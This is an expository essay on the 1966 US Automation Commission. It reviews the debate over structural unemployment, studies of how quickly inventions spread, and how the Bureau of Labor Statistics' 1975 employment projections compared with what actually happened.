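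Solow had used Denmark as a test. Danish officials spent much of the 1950s trying to train technicians and attract factories to depressed rural areas, with little success, and people there had begun to call unemployment structural. After 1957 the country's trade position improved and the government let the economy expand. Unemployment among unskilled workers fell from 13.5 percent in the spring of 1957 to 2.6 percent in the autumn of 1962. Solow had heard that by then firms were moving factories out of Copenhagen to find labour in the countryside. Denmark is small and its workers differed from America's, but the case is close to an experiment, since officials had already tried structural remedies when higher demand brought unemployment down.

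American employers also ranked workers by race. White high school dropouts had lower unemployment than black high school graduates, which schooling alone can't explain. The Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964) predicted that black unemployment "cannot be expected to drop substantially", but the rate for nonwhite workers, most of whom were black, fell from nearly 10 percent in 1964 to a little over 6 percent in 1969. It was still about twice the white rate in both years. Employers had hired more black workers but continued to prefer white ones.

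### The structural case

Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, was the most persistent critic of this way of thinking. In *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979), he looked back on the dispute and restated his argument. He believed that new technology and the rise and decline of industries had put a "twist" in the demand for labour since the war. Farms and factories needed fewer workers with little schooling, while hospitals, schools and research laboratories needed more workers with a lot of it. Workers were adapting, but too slowly, so unemployment was rising among the less educated while it fell among the better educated.

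He thought spending mattered and supported the tax cut of 1964, but he called it a one-legged ladder. He expected most of the new jobs to go to people who were already well placed. He also expected employers to run short of skilled workers and bid up their wages, causing inflation before unemployment fell to 4 percent.

The Council of Economic Advisers disagreed and blamed "fiscal drag", meaning that tax revenues rose faster than government spending in every recovery and cut the recovery short. It did not oppose training programmes but thought they could do little until a tax cut had created the jobs. The budget reflected these priorities, with $130 million for the main training programme and a tax cut worth about $13 billion. About 58,000 people finished courses under that programme in 1964, equal to 1.5 percent of the average number unemployed.

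Solow noticed that the structural explanation also had political appeal for opponents of deficit spending, including the chairman of the Federal Reserve, because it let them blame unemployment on unemployed workers' lack of skills. That is a reason to be wary of some of its supporters, but not of Killingsworth, who wanted the government to spend billions of dollars hiring the poor.

Council economists relied heavily on a 1961 congressional study, mainly by Edward Kalachek. He measured how unemployment in particular occupations and industries had moved with the general rate from 1948 to 1957, and used that pattern to calculate what each group's rate should have been in 1960. In most of the groups that seemed vulnerable to technology, unemployment was lower than expected. Among blue-collar workers as a whole, it had risen less than past experience suggested.

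Killingsworth protested that this refuted a claim nobody had made. Kalachek had tested for a sudden burst of structural change after mid-1957 in an economy with enough jobs, while the structuralists had described gradual change in an economy that was also short of demand. Killingsworth also objected to the categories. In the comments by Killingsworth and colleagues, he pointed out that nearly half of the census's "operatives", whom people took to be factory hands, worked outside manufacturing, and that "professional" workers included nuclear physicists and lion tamers.

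He was right that such mixed categories could hide a twist, but his own figures on schooling were open to a similar complaint. The least educated group shrank and aged every year as its members retired, so by the 1960s it was no longer the same sort of group it had been just after the war.

### The test from 1964 to 1969

About a year after the tax cut, when unemployment was 4.8 percent, Killingsworth wrote that further tax cuts could no longer reduce it significantly. He told Congress in April 1965 that the cut had left hard-core unemployment "virtually untouched". The teenage unemployment rate was 14.5 percent, the same as a year before, and the gap between the black and white rates had widened slightly. He also reported that practically all informed observers expected unemployment to rise later that year.

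Unemployment fell to 4.1 percent by December. His verdict had been premature, and his forecast was wrong. The Council had hardly done better. In 1962 it had promised 4 percent by the middle of 1963, but the rate then was 5.6 percent, and in early 1965 it too expected an average of about 5 percent for the year.

Unemployment continued to fall, to 3.3 percent early in 1969, and many economists considered the matter closed. Killingsworth thought they were giving the tax cut credit for other people's work. From early 1964 the rate had fallen by 2.1 points, and he attributed 1.6 of them to other causes:

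| Cause | Effect on the unemployment rate by 1969 |
|---|---|
| Young men in the armed forces, or in college because of the war | −0.9 points |
| Larger jobs programmes, and a 1965 decision to count the people in them as employed | −0.5 points |
| Changes to the definition of unemployment in 1967 | −0.2 points |

Without these, he concluded, the rate would not have gone below about 4.9 percent.

His points about the changes of definition and the draft are fair, but the dates don't fit his conclusion very well. Unemployment was already 4.1 percent at the end of 1965, when the United States had fewer than 200,000 troops in Vietnam, compared with more than 500,000 three years later. Even if the jobs programmes had already lowered the rate by their full half a point, it would have been 4.6 percent without them, lower than he thought the economy could have managed by 1969.

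He also reported that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, and treated this as evidence against the demand school, but military orders are a form of demand. If Pentagon spending could put unskilled people into factories, then those people had been employable all along and had needed only more spending, which is roughly what the commission believed. The war does show that the tax cut alone did not bring about 3.3 percent unemployment, but it doesn't show that the workers employers hire last lacked the skills for the jobs.

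Killingsworth also cited a fall in the number of less-educated men with jobs from 1965 to 1969, despite the boom. The twist could have caused this, but so could older men retiring, and the total doesn't show which.

His prediction about inflation was more accurate. Consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965, so unemployment could get close to 4 percent without the inflation he expected. But inflation rose once unemployment fell below 4 percent, and by 1969 prices were rising by more than 5 percent a year. The commission had wanted unemployment at 3.5 percent or lower by the beginning of 1967. Unemployment reached that level in 1968, when inflation was already above 4 percent.

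The Harvard economist Wassily Leontief had seen this weakness when he reviewed the report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He asked what would prevent extra spending from going into higher wages and prices, and complained that the commissioners had not even raised the question. That is a little unfair, because they discussed inflation several times and hoped that training would relieve shortages of skilled labour. But beyond training, they offered only a phrase about developing "effective means" of controlling inflation. The government had voluntary guideposts meant to hold wage rises to 3.2 percent, but Leontief noted that recent settlements had gone far beyond them.

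On balance, the commission was right that demand was the main cause of the fall in unemployment to about 4 percent. It was too confident about how much further raising demand could reduce unemployment in peacetime, and about the side effects.

### Productivity after 1973

The members did not expect productivity to grow much faster over the next ten years than it had since the war, though they thought growth might accelerate moderately after that. Their forecast was cautious for 1966, when others were predicting explosive growth, but it still proved too high. Their 2.8 percent figure covered the whole economy, including government. The matching rate for private business was 3.2 percent, but private productivity grew by between 2 and 2.5 percent a year from 1965 to 1975.

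The later acceleration did not happen either. After 1973, productivity growth in private business fell to a little over 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade, less than half its earlier rate. Economists still disagree about why. The commission can claim to have been much closer than those who predicted cybernation, but like almost everyone, it was wrong about the direction of the long-run change.

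It also underestimated labour force growth, projecting 1.9 percent a year from 1965 to 1975. The actual rate was about 2.3 percent, largely because many more women took paid jobs. Output grew by about 3 percent a year, well short of the 4 percent or more that the members had called for. Unemployment averaged 8.5 percent in 1975.

These years provide a much better test of the commission's main idea than the boom did. If machines were the chief cause of high unemployment, unemployment should have fallen when productivity growth slowed, but it rose. This is independent evidence for the commission's claim that technology was not to blame. The other half of the claim, that any rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, is harder to accept. The Federal Reserve did restrain the economy to fight inflation, but it also faced a fourfold rise in the price of oil, and more government spending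 would have made inflation worse.

By 1978, with unemployment at 5.7 percent, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said that policy had to deal with specific structural problems. Killingsworth observed that the chairman in 1963 had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from almost the same rate, 5.6 percent, and he took the change as vindication. He was partly justified, since the country now had both high unemployment and high inflation, which a tax cut could not cure. But the labor force was also absorbing a huge number of young and inexperienced workers, and he could not separate their effect from that of technology. Unemployment fell to about 4 percent in 2000 and about 3.5 percent in 2019, with low inflation both times and far more computers, so the problems of the 1970s were not a permanent effect of automation.

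### Pay

The commission judged the economy mainly by how many people had jobs, but it also considered whether those jobs paid enough. It reported that about half of the 35 million Americans in poverty lived in families whose breadwinner worked full time, and that a displaced worker would probably have to accept a lower wage. It did not forecast how technology would change the pay of one group compared with another.

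Solow, a member of the commission, had already described the problem in a 1962 essay, later extracted as *52 Years Ago* (Solow, 2014). He dismissed the idea of mass technological unemployment but warned that a worker who has spent a lifetime building up a skill can suffer a "sudden capital loss" on it. A printer whose craft becomes obsolete may well find another job, but he will be paid as a beginner, and the unemployment figures will not reflect his lower pay.

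Solow's argument with the structuralists supported the same conclusion. They said that an expanding economy would run out of skilled workers and stall. He replied that, in textbook economics, skilled workers' pay would rise relative to that of unskilled workers, and employers would adjust. This is a good answer to the question about jobs, but it also implies that Killingsworth's twist, if real, would eventually widen the pay gap.

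The commission did not discuss wages, and at the end of the ten years it considered, this omission looked harmless. It had noted that the supply of educated workers was growing quickly, and in the 1970s so many young people graduated that the pay advantage of a college degree shrank. Then growth in the number of graduates slowed while employers' demand for them kept rising. In 1979, full-time workers with a college degree earned roughly 50% more than those who had only finished high school. By the mid-2000s, they earned nearly twice as much.

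Blue-collar men did particularly badly. After inflation, the hourly pay of men with only a high school diploma fell by more than a tenth between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, though the exact figure depends on the price index. Technology was one cause, along with imports, weaker unions and a minimum wage that lagged behind prices. Many men also stopped looking for work, so they were no longer counted as unemployed. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from about 97 percent in 1965 to about 88 percent in 2015, with the steepest fall among the less educated.

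Killingsworth deserves more credit than he got in the 1960s because he identified a real shift in what employers wanted. He looked for its effects in unemployment, but in the long run it had larger effects on pay and on the number of men who stopped looking for work. In 2014, Conversable Economist compared the report with current thinking and judged that economists would now give inequality at least as much attention as job loss.

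Leontief was thinking of a different division, between people who live by their labour and people who own the machines. He asked readers of The New York Review of Books to imagine a commission on the future of horses, appointed in 1907. Its staff would have found that the horse population had long been growing, that horses were eating better and that their working year was getting shorter. They would have projected these trends forward and recommended enough spending to keep every horse employed. But the lorry and the tractor then arrived, and no amount of spending could have kept the horses in work.

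The claim that technology eliminates "jobs, not work" is true only while people can do some things better or more cheaply than machines. The commissioners assumed this without arguing for it. The assumption was safe for the ten years they had to consider, because no machine of 1966 could do more than a small part of what an ordinary worker did. People now make the comparison with horses about AI. Leontief did not think voters would let themselves be treated like horses. He expected them to use politics to claim a share of what the machines produced, and he thought the minimum income the commission had asked Congress to study could by itself make up for anything labour lost.

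## Studies of how fast past inventions spread

The US Automation Commission's growth figures covered only the past, so its members could not use them to rule out that a machine still in a laboratory in 1966 would empty offices or factories before 1975. To judge that risk, they looked at how long earlier inventions had taken to come into ordinary use. Officials in Washington had tried something similar in 1937, and their work is fairly easy to assess because they named the inventions they had in mind.

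### The 1937 report

The National Resources Committee, a New Deal planning agency, published *Technological Trends and National Policy* in July 1937. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the research. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the report was 450,000 words long, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

The newspaper article *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* summarized the committee's argument that the country might have looked very different if the government of 1900 had foreseen how the telephone, the car, the aeroplane, the cinema, rayon and radio would develop. All of these except the aeroplane already existed in some form in 1900, and the telephone was more than 20 years old, but officials had failed to foresee how people would use them.

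Ogburn cared more about predicting the effects of inventions than the inventions themselves. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) describes his view that a new machine first changes the industries that make or use it, then institutions such as the family and government, and finally what people believe. Each step takes time, which planners could use to prepare.

In 1933 Ogburn and his colleague Colum Gilfillan reported that the most important inventions took between 15 and 50 years to develop, with an average of 33. The figure depended heavily on the starting point they chose. Two years later Gilfillan estimated that it took 50 years to get from the first working machine or patent to important use, and another 176 to get from the first idea to that machine or patent. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) explains that he also believed inventions grow by small additions, rather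 like living species, and not by sudden strokes of genius. If so, a careful observer should be able to spot an important invention long before most people own one.

The committee picked 13 inventions that "may soon be widely used", and Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) listed them. The magazine printed the sixth as synthetic fibre, but the newspaper article has synthetic rubber, which is more likely to be correct because artificial fibres were already on the list.

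| Invention | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Picked nearly the whole crop by the end of the 1960s |
| Air conditioning | Spread to homes from the 1950s |
| Plastics | Replaced wood, metal and glass in countless products |
| Photoelectric cell | Became common in automatic doors, counters and sorting machines |
| Cotton-like and wool-like fibres from cellulose | Sold well, until nylon and polyester overtook them |
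| Synthetic rubber | Became a large industry during the Second World War |
| Prefabricated houses | Remained a small part of the market |
| Television | Reached most homes in the 1950s |
| Facsimile transmission | Reached ordinary offices in the 1980s |
| Car trailers | Developed into mobile homes, a common form of cheap housing |
| Petrol from coal | Never competed with petrol from oil |
| Autogyros and helicopters | Helicopters found military and rescue work; autogyros faded away |
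| Crops grown in tanks of nutrients | Remained a speciality |

About half of these were clear successes within about 20 years, which is a respectable rate. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts' predictions were hardly more accurate than other people's.

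Some of the committee's successful predictions were easier to make than they look. *A Survey of SPS* (PRC, 1976), a study of solar power satellites that includes histories of several older inventions, counts 17 experimental television stations operating in 1937. Engineers could already broadcast television, so the committee had only to guess that the public would want it. But Americans had just 10,000 or so sets when the war stopped production in 1942, and the industry didn't grow quickly until after 1945.

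Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. This is a problem for Ogburn's approach, because he thought the effects were the part worth predicting. Yet the committee's most impressive forecast was about an effect. It warned that the cotton picker might displace millions of field workers in the South. In 1966 Howard Bowen, the chairman of the US Automation Commission, listed the cotton picker among the machines that had sent farm workers to the cities and pushed many Black families off the land. Wartime factory jobs had also drawn people north before the machine picked much of the crop, but the committee was right about which workers would be displaced and where.

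The list also has some famous gaps, including nuclear power, the electronic computer, the jet engine, radar and penicillin. The committee could not be blamed for missing nuclear power, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the splitting of uranium in 1938, a year after the report came out, according to the *Chronology of the Discovery and Development of Nuclear Power Generation*. But Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, British engineers had tested radar in 1935, and Frank Whittle had run a jet engine a few months before the report came out. Military secrecy hid radar from the committee, and few people outside the specialist laboratories saw what penicillin could do.

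### Lynn, Mansfield and the question of pace

In 1965 the commission wanted to know whether inventions were reaching the market faster than they used to. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations from the previous 60 to 70 years and divided the early history of each into two stages. Incubation ran from the basic discovery until somebody saw its commercial potential and put money into it. Commercial development ran from then until the first product went on sale.

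Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, illustrate the stages. According to PRC, incubation began with a 1930 patent for controlling machine tools by punched cards and ended 18 years later, in 1948, when the Air Force paid an inventor's company to look into the idea. Commercial development took another seven years, until manufacturers exhibited the first commercial machines in 1955.

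Lynn's averages, as the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress printed them, were:

| Period | Incubation (years) | Commercial development (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Commercial development took slightly longer between the wars than before, so the commission overstated a little when it wrote that every step had accelerated. Most of the speedup came from shorter incubation. Lynn also found that new products spread through the economy faster between the wars than at the start of the century, but only slightly faster again after 1945.

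The 20 inventions were spread over three periods, so each had fewer than seven on average. If one of seven postwar inventions had taken 30 years to incubate instead of nine, the average for the group would have been 12. The mix of inventions also matters, because those that private industry paid for took 31 years in total, while those that the federal government paid for took only 19. The government paid for much of the important postwar technology, including much of the early work on computers and nuclear power. Part of the speedup in Lynn's figures may therefore have come from the government becoming a bigger customer, rather than from inventions in general moving faster.

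Edwin Mansfield studied how 12 innovations, including the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine and the high-speed bottle filler, spread through four industries. On average, about 14 years passed between an invention and its first commercial use. It then took one to 15 years for half the firms in the industry to adopt it. He saw only a slight and unclear tendency for newer inventions to spread faster.

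Mansfield counted a firm as an adopter as soon as it introduced the innovation on any scale, so a railway with one diesel and hundreds of steam engines counted the same as one that had switched completely. His figures therefore understate how long the old equipment lasted. Steam and diesel locomotives ran side by side for at least 30 years.

The two men agreed that inventions usually take a long time to matter, but only Lynn found that the process had sped up markedly. The commissioners leaned towards Lynn's view but admitted that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive".

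### What was already visible in 1965

The members drew a rule of thumb from these studies. A major discovery might take as long as 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. An invention that was going to have a large effect by 1975 would then need to be on sale by about 1970. Lynn's postwar inventions had needed about five years of commercial development, so somebody would already be developing such an invention in 1965. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress concluded that most such discoveries were "already at least in a readily identifiable stage of commercial development".

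The phrase "as long as" was wrong, because fourteen years was an average, not a maximum, in both Mansfield's study and Lynn's postwar group. Many inventions would take longer, which did not weaken the conclusion, but some would take less time, and those could catch the country by surprise.

The members also forecast that there would probably be no sharp break in technical progress in the next ten years. They based this partly on the productivity figures and partly on these lags, since a machine that takes a decade or two to spread can't transform the whole economy in three or four years.

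Computers are the obvious test because the people who predicted cybernation had them in mind. PRC dates the first commercial electronic computer to 1951 and the first deliveries of computers with integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip, to 1965. The country had about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s, according to a retrospective in The American Interest. By 1975 it had several times as many, and they mostly did work that computers had begun to do by 1965, such as payrolls, bank accounts and airline bookings. Computers that controlled industrial processes followed a similar path. Texaco had one running part of a refinery in 1959, and by 1975 they were common in refineries, steelworks and power stations.

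Numerically controlled machine tools spread more slowly than the rule implied. Most machine-tool makers were exhibiting them by 1965, ten years after their commercial debut. Yet in the late 1970s they made up only about 2 percent of the machine tools in American metalworking, although each could do much more work than an ordinary one. This supports the forecast of no sharp break, but also shows that five years was often far too short for an invention to have a large effect.

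The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked ahead more directly, by examining what firms were installing in one industry after another. It covered 36 industries in 1964 for the president's labour-management committee and updated that work in a bulletin (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1966). The American Interest credits the commission with a survey of 36 industries and reports that 16 of them seemed unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. That forecast was too cautious if automation includes computers in accounts departments.

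The commission's inference works better for ruling technologies out than for predicting which ones will spread. In 1961 General Motors put an industrial robot to work in New Jersey, lifting red-hot door handles out of a die-casting machine. The technology was identifiable by 1965, but labour was plentiful, the robot was expensive, and few American manufacturers bought one over the next decade. John Diebold, the automation consultant, wrongly expected videophones to be commonplace by 1969. Shipping containers were also identifiable in 1965, and they had transformed the docks by 1975. Lynn and Mansfield's averages gave no way to predict which of these technologies would spread.

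The commissioners' claim is harder to check than those of Ogburn's committee, which named 13 inventions, because they gave no list and used the loose words "most", "major" and "significant". On a fair reading they were still right, since the main break in those ten years was the productivity slowdown after 1973.

### The microprocessor and the fast cases

Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. No company was developing one in 1965, so the commission could not have identified it. By 1975 it was in some calculators, instruments and hobbyists' computers, but its effect on the economy was still tiny. The forecast held for the ten years that Congress had asked about, but it would have been a poor guide to the next ten, as governments were already worrying about the chip by 1978.

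The pocket calculator came closer to being an exception to the rule. Patrick Haggerty's company, Texas Instruments, began work on one in 1965, while he was serving on the commission. Affordable models went on sale in the early 1970s, and by 1976 the slide rule was nearly obsolete. The calculator was technically in commercial development when the commission was writing, but it was hardly "readily identifiable" to anyone outside the company. Still, the industry it damaged was small, so it doesn't refute a claim about most major discoveries.

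PRC, which used Lynn's table ten years later, noted large differences between the 20 inventions, particularly in incubation. It thought the averages of 19 years for incubation and seven for commercial development were "not particularly important" in themselves. Military urgency could greatly shorten the process. The United States exploded an atomic bomb seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission, although commercial nuclear power took until 1960.

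Both samples included only inventions that had succeeded, so they can show how long success usually takes but not how often inventions fail. Studying only successes also makes recent inventions seem to spread faster than they do. Norman Woodland and Bernard Silver patented a form of barcode in 1952, but no supermarket scanned a modern one until 1974. In 1965 nobody would have listed the barcode among the major postwar innovations, because it was not yet widely used. The recent inventions that already looked important by then were the ones that had spread quickly.

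The lag can also vary with economic conditions. The National Academies panel of 1987 pointed out that bringing an invention to market costs far more than inventing it, so the timing is likely to depend on the investment climate and on how many customers firms expect. The same technology can therefore reach the market sooner in a boom than in a slump.

The biggest problem in measuring the spread of computers was that the product kept changing. Time's *American Ingenuity* describes a vacuum-tube computer of 1953 that filled an area the size of a football field and needed 300 tons of air-conditioning equipment. Transistors and integrated circuits made such machines obsolete. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the late 1970s, legislators heard that American chip and computer companies had expanded production and cut prices as they gained experience, which brought in new customers. A diesel locomotive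 in 1955 did much the same job as one in 1940, so it made sense to ask what share of railways had bought one. Many eventual computer buyers, by contrast, could not have afforded or housed the machines of 1965.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reviews 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication proved correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. A plausible reason is that electronic components were improving steadily, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, had plotted this trend in a magazine article in April 1965 and projected that a single chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. The commission had been meeting for three months when his article appeared, but its chapter on the pace of change does not discuss the falling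 cost of computing.

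## Job projections for 1975 checked against the outcome

The US Automation Commission had some confidence, based on past inventions, that no unknown machine would transform the economy before 1975. It couldn't tell from them how many clerks, machinists or farm workers the country would need by then, so it asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a projection. The commission printed the main tables in its own report and based arguments on them, so it shares responsibility for how accurate they were.

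### How the Bureau made the projections

Max Carey, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explained the method in the Bureau's *Monthly Labor Review* (1980). He was describing projections that his colleagues finished in 1967, but the commission's account of its own projections includes the same elements.

The Bureau first projected the size of the labour force. Everyone who would be old enough to work in 1975 was already alive, so statisticians only had to estimate what share of each group would want a job. They then subtracted the armed forces and assumed that 3 percent of the remaining labour force would be unemployed. The 1967 version projected a labour force of 92.6 million, including 2.7 million in the armed forces. That left 89.9 million civilians, of whom 87.2 million would be working.

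They then divided the jobs among industries, using past trends, studies of new machinery and a model of what industries buy from one another. Finally, they estimated the mix of occupations in each industry. An industry expected to employ 200,000 people, a tenth of them clerks, would need 20,000 clerks, and adding up the clerks in every industry gave the national figure. The 1967 version covered 162 occupations in 124 industries. For a few occupations the Bureau used a better method, such as projecting the number of schoolteachers from the number of children and the trend in pupils per teacher.

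New technology could change the projections by reducing the number of workers an industry needed or by changing its mix of occupations. The Bureau knew much less about the mix, because its only comprehensive figures came from the 1950 and 1960 censuses, which gave little basis for judging a trend.

The Bureau assumed 3 percent unemployment because the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had told it to suppose that neither the public nor officials would let slow growth return. In a note to the tables, the commission added that 3 percent did not imply "a willingness to accept that level of unemployment". The actual rate in 1975, the low point of a severe recession, was 8.5 percent.

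### The projections beside the outcome

The actual figures below come from Carey's article and one by Howard Davis in the same issue. All are in millions. A plus sign means the Bureau projected too many.

| Group | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1974 | Actual 1975 | Error in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 70.4 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 84.8 | +5% |
| Manufacturing | 17.3 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 | +8% |
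| State and local government | 7.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 11.9 | +2% |
| Service industries | 8.6 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 13.9 | −12% |
| Farm workers, including farmers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | +19% |
| Professional and technical workers | 8.6 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 12.7 | +4% |
| Operatives | 12.9 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 12.9 | +15% |
| Labourers outside farms and mines | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | −10% |

The figures for manufacturing, government and service industries count jobs on employers' payrolls, so they leave out the self-employed and count someone with two employers twice. The other figures come from a household survey, which counts each worker once and includes the self-employed. Service industries here are businesses such as hospitals, hotels and law firms. Service workers are people in occupations such as cook, guard and waiter, whoever employs them.

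Two definitions changed between the projection and the outcome. In 1964 the household survey counted workers from the age of 14, but in 1967 the Bureau raised the limit to 16. About a million 14- and 15-year-olds had been working in 1964, and removing them probably explains most of the difference between the commission's 88.7 million and the later version's 87.2 million. Measured against 87.2 million, the error in the total was only 2.9 percent. The Census Bureau also reclassified occupations for 1970. This hardly affects the broad groups, since each kept at least 95 percent of its workers, but it makes many detailed occupations impossible to compare.

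The Bureau projected 75.9 million payroll jobs for 1975, and employers reported 76.9 million despite a recession. Total employment still fell short of the projection because fewer people worked outside the payroll system, as farmers, shopkeepers or household servants, and because the survey no longer counted the youngest workers.

The Bureau's central prediction about industries was a shift from goods to services. It expected farms, factories, mines and building sites to provide 36 percent of jobs in 1975, down from 41 percent in 1964. The actual figure was about 32 percent. The recession exaggerated the fall, but even in 1974 the share was below 35 percent. The Bureau expected mining jobs to decline slightly to 620,000, but they had risen to 752,000 by 1975, after the price of oil had jumped.

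### Why the factory figure was wrong

The Bureau projected 1.42 million more factory jobs for 1975 than there were. To find out how much of this error was due to the recession, one can make a simple estimate of 1975 employment without it by drawing a straight line between the figures for 1974 and 1978, the years on either side of the worst of the slump. On that line, factories would have employed 20.18 million people in 1975, out of 80.31 million on all payrolls.

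The recession therefore removed about 1.85 million factory jobs. The Bureau's projection of 19.74 million was too high by less than that, so without the recession it would have been slightly too low.

That near miss is the result of two larger errors that partly offset each other. The Bureau projected 4.4 million fewer total payroll jobs than the line implies. At the 26 percent share it gave factories, that lowered its factory figure by 1.15 million. But factories' share on the line was only 25.1 percent, and the Bureau's higher share raised its factory figure by 0.72 million.

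| Source of the error | Effect on projected minus actual factory jobs |
|---|---|
| Recession | +1.85 million |
| Too few jobs projected in the whole economy | −1.15 million |
| Too large a share given to factories | +0.72 million |
| Total | +1.42 million |

A different choice of normal year would change these numbers. Unemployment was about 6 percent in both 1974 and 1978, so a 1975 with the 3 percent that the Bureau assumed would have had even more factory jobs. The Bureau probably did not overestimate how many people American factories could employ in good times, since they employed 20.5 million in 1978. It underestimated how quickly the rest of the economy would grow.

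### Would a ruler have done as well?

An elaborate projection is worth its cost only if it beats a cheap one. The cheapest is to assume that each industry will keep changing at its average annual percentage rate from 1947 to 1964. In millions, that gives:

| Group | 1947–64 trend extended to 1975 | Bureau's projection | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payroll jobs | 69.8 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Manufacturing | 18.5 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
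| State and local government | 11.4 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| Service industries | 12.1 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Everyone working in farming | 3.4 | about 3.8 | 3.4 |

The Bureau's projection of total jobs was much more accurate than a trend line, because the Bureau knew that the baby boomers were about to start work and a trend line did not include them. The Bureau also did better on state and local government, where schools were a large employer, and very slightly better on services.

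The trend was almost exactly right for manufacturing, but only by luck. Checked against 1974, it would have been 1.6 million too low. The trend also beat the Bureau's projection for farming, and that comparison is fairer because the recession had little effect on farm jobs. The Bureau expected the decline in farm jobs to slow, but it did not.

### The Bureau's own evaluations

The *Monthly Labor Review* published three evaluations of projections for 1975. Paul Ryscavage examined the labour force in April 1979, Paul Christy and Karen Horowitz examined output and industry employment that August, and Carey examined occupations in June 1980. Christy and Horowitz evaluated projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1972) had made for the economy after the Vietnam war, and Carey evaluated the 1967 version, so neither article evaluated the commission's projections.

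*How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (Fullerton, 1982) found that the labour force was larger than the Bureau had expected, and that the Bureau had projected too many men and too few women. According to Davis's figures, the share of women working or looking for work rose from 41.6 to 50.1 percent between 1968 and 1978, and women filled more than half of the 18.5 million jobs that employers added.

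Underestimating the labour force made the Bureau's employment projection look more accurate than it was. Carey calculated that with the correct labour force and the same assumption of 3 percent unemployment, the Bureau would have overstated employment by 5.9 percent instead of 2.9 percent. More women worked than the Bureau had expected, which partly offset the jobs lost in the recession.

For the nine broad occupational groups, he found an average error of 6.1 percent. The same calculation for the commission's figures gives about 8 percent, partly because they include the youngest workers. He also compared the projections with 1974 and 1976, in case the recession had caused the error, but the average error was still 4.8 percent for 1974 and 6.0 percent for 1976.

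The projections for detailed occupations were much less accurate. Carey could compare 76 of the 162 with the outcome, and the average error was 20.8 percent. The Bureau projected 43 percent too few personnel workers and 136 percent too many plasterers. Straight-line extensions of the trend from 1960 to 1967 did worse on average, with an error of 26.2 percent, but were closer than the Bureau's full method for about half the occupations. They had the advantage of two more years of data. They also gave two occupations a negative number of workers, which Carey had to correct by hand.

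He found that the Bureau predicted growth far better than decline. Of the 76 occupations, 60 grew between 1960 and 1975, and the Bureau had expected growth in 59 of them. It had expected decline in only five of the 16 that lost workers. This is his most important finding for anyone interested in automation, because people had wanted an inquiry largely to learn which jobs machines would eliminate.

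The Bureau of Labor Statistics had usually known about the machines that upset its projections, but said that in most cases it lacked data on how much labour they would save. It assumed that people would buy enough extra knitwear to make up for faster machinery, but the number of knitters fell from 44,000 to 25,000 even though people bought more than it expected. It projected 452,000 telephone operators, a quarter more than in 1960, but automatic exchanges held the number to 344,000. Its projection for typesetters was nearly exact, with an expected fall from 182,500 to 155,000 and an actual figure of 154,000.

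The Bureau's projections could also be too low. Banks were buying computers throughout the period, and the Bureau expected them to employ 263,000 tellers in 1975. They employed 350,000, nearly three times as many as in 1960.

Carey then tried to find out which step of the method had failed. In a revised version of the projections, he replaced the projected industry totals with the actual ones for 1974 and kept the projected mix of occupations. The average error barely changed, going from 16.2 to 16.3 percent. Many of the better projections had been right because a mistake about the industry offset a mistake about the mix, so correcting only the industry totals made them less accurate. For instance, the Bureau had overestimated how many optometrists each health business would employ but underestimated how much those businesses would grow.

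The Bureau had long doubted the accuracy of the census figures on occupations, and in 1970 it began collecting better ones with the states. Projections didn't improve quickly, and Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that the ten-year projections for 1980 were not quite as accurate as those for 1975. Rosenthal (1999) reviewed several decades of projections in *The quality of BLS projections* and concluded that the Bureau had projected broad occupational trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over time.

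### Jobs for the unskilled

The Bureau's main conclusion for the commission was that demand for less skilled workers would not fall by 1975, although their share of all jobs would shrink. This prediction contradicted people who expected cybernation to make unskilled labour worthless.

The projection was right. Labourers, operatives and service workers together numbered 25.8 million in 1964 and 28.6 million in 1975, while their share of employment fell from about 37 to 34 percent. Their number rose despite the recession and the new age limit, which removed many unskilled young workers from the count. With farm workers included, the increase is smaller, from 30.2 to 31.6 million. The Bureau expected the number of labourers to stay the same, but it grew by half a million.

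However, the kind of unskilled work changed more than the Bureau had foreseen. It projected nearly two million additional operatives, the group that includes most machine workers in factories, but their number had not grown by 1975. The recession was only part of the reason, since there were still 560,000 fewer operatives in 1976 than in 1974, even though total employment was well above its 1974 level. Almost all the growth was in service occupations. The number of cooks outside private homes, for example, nearly doubled between 1960 and 1975, to about a million.

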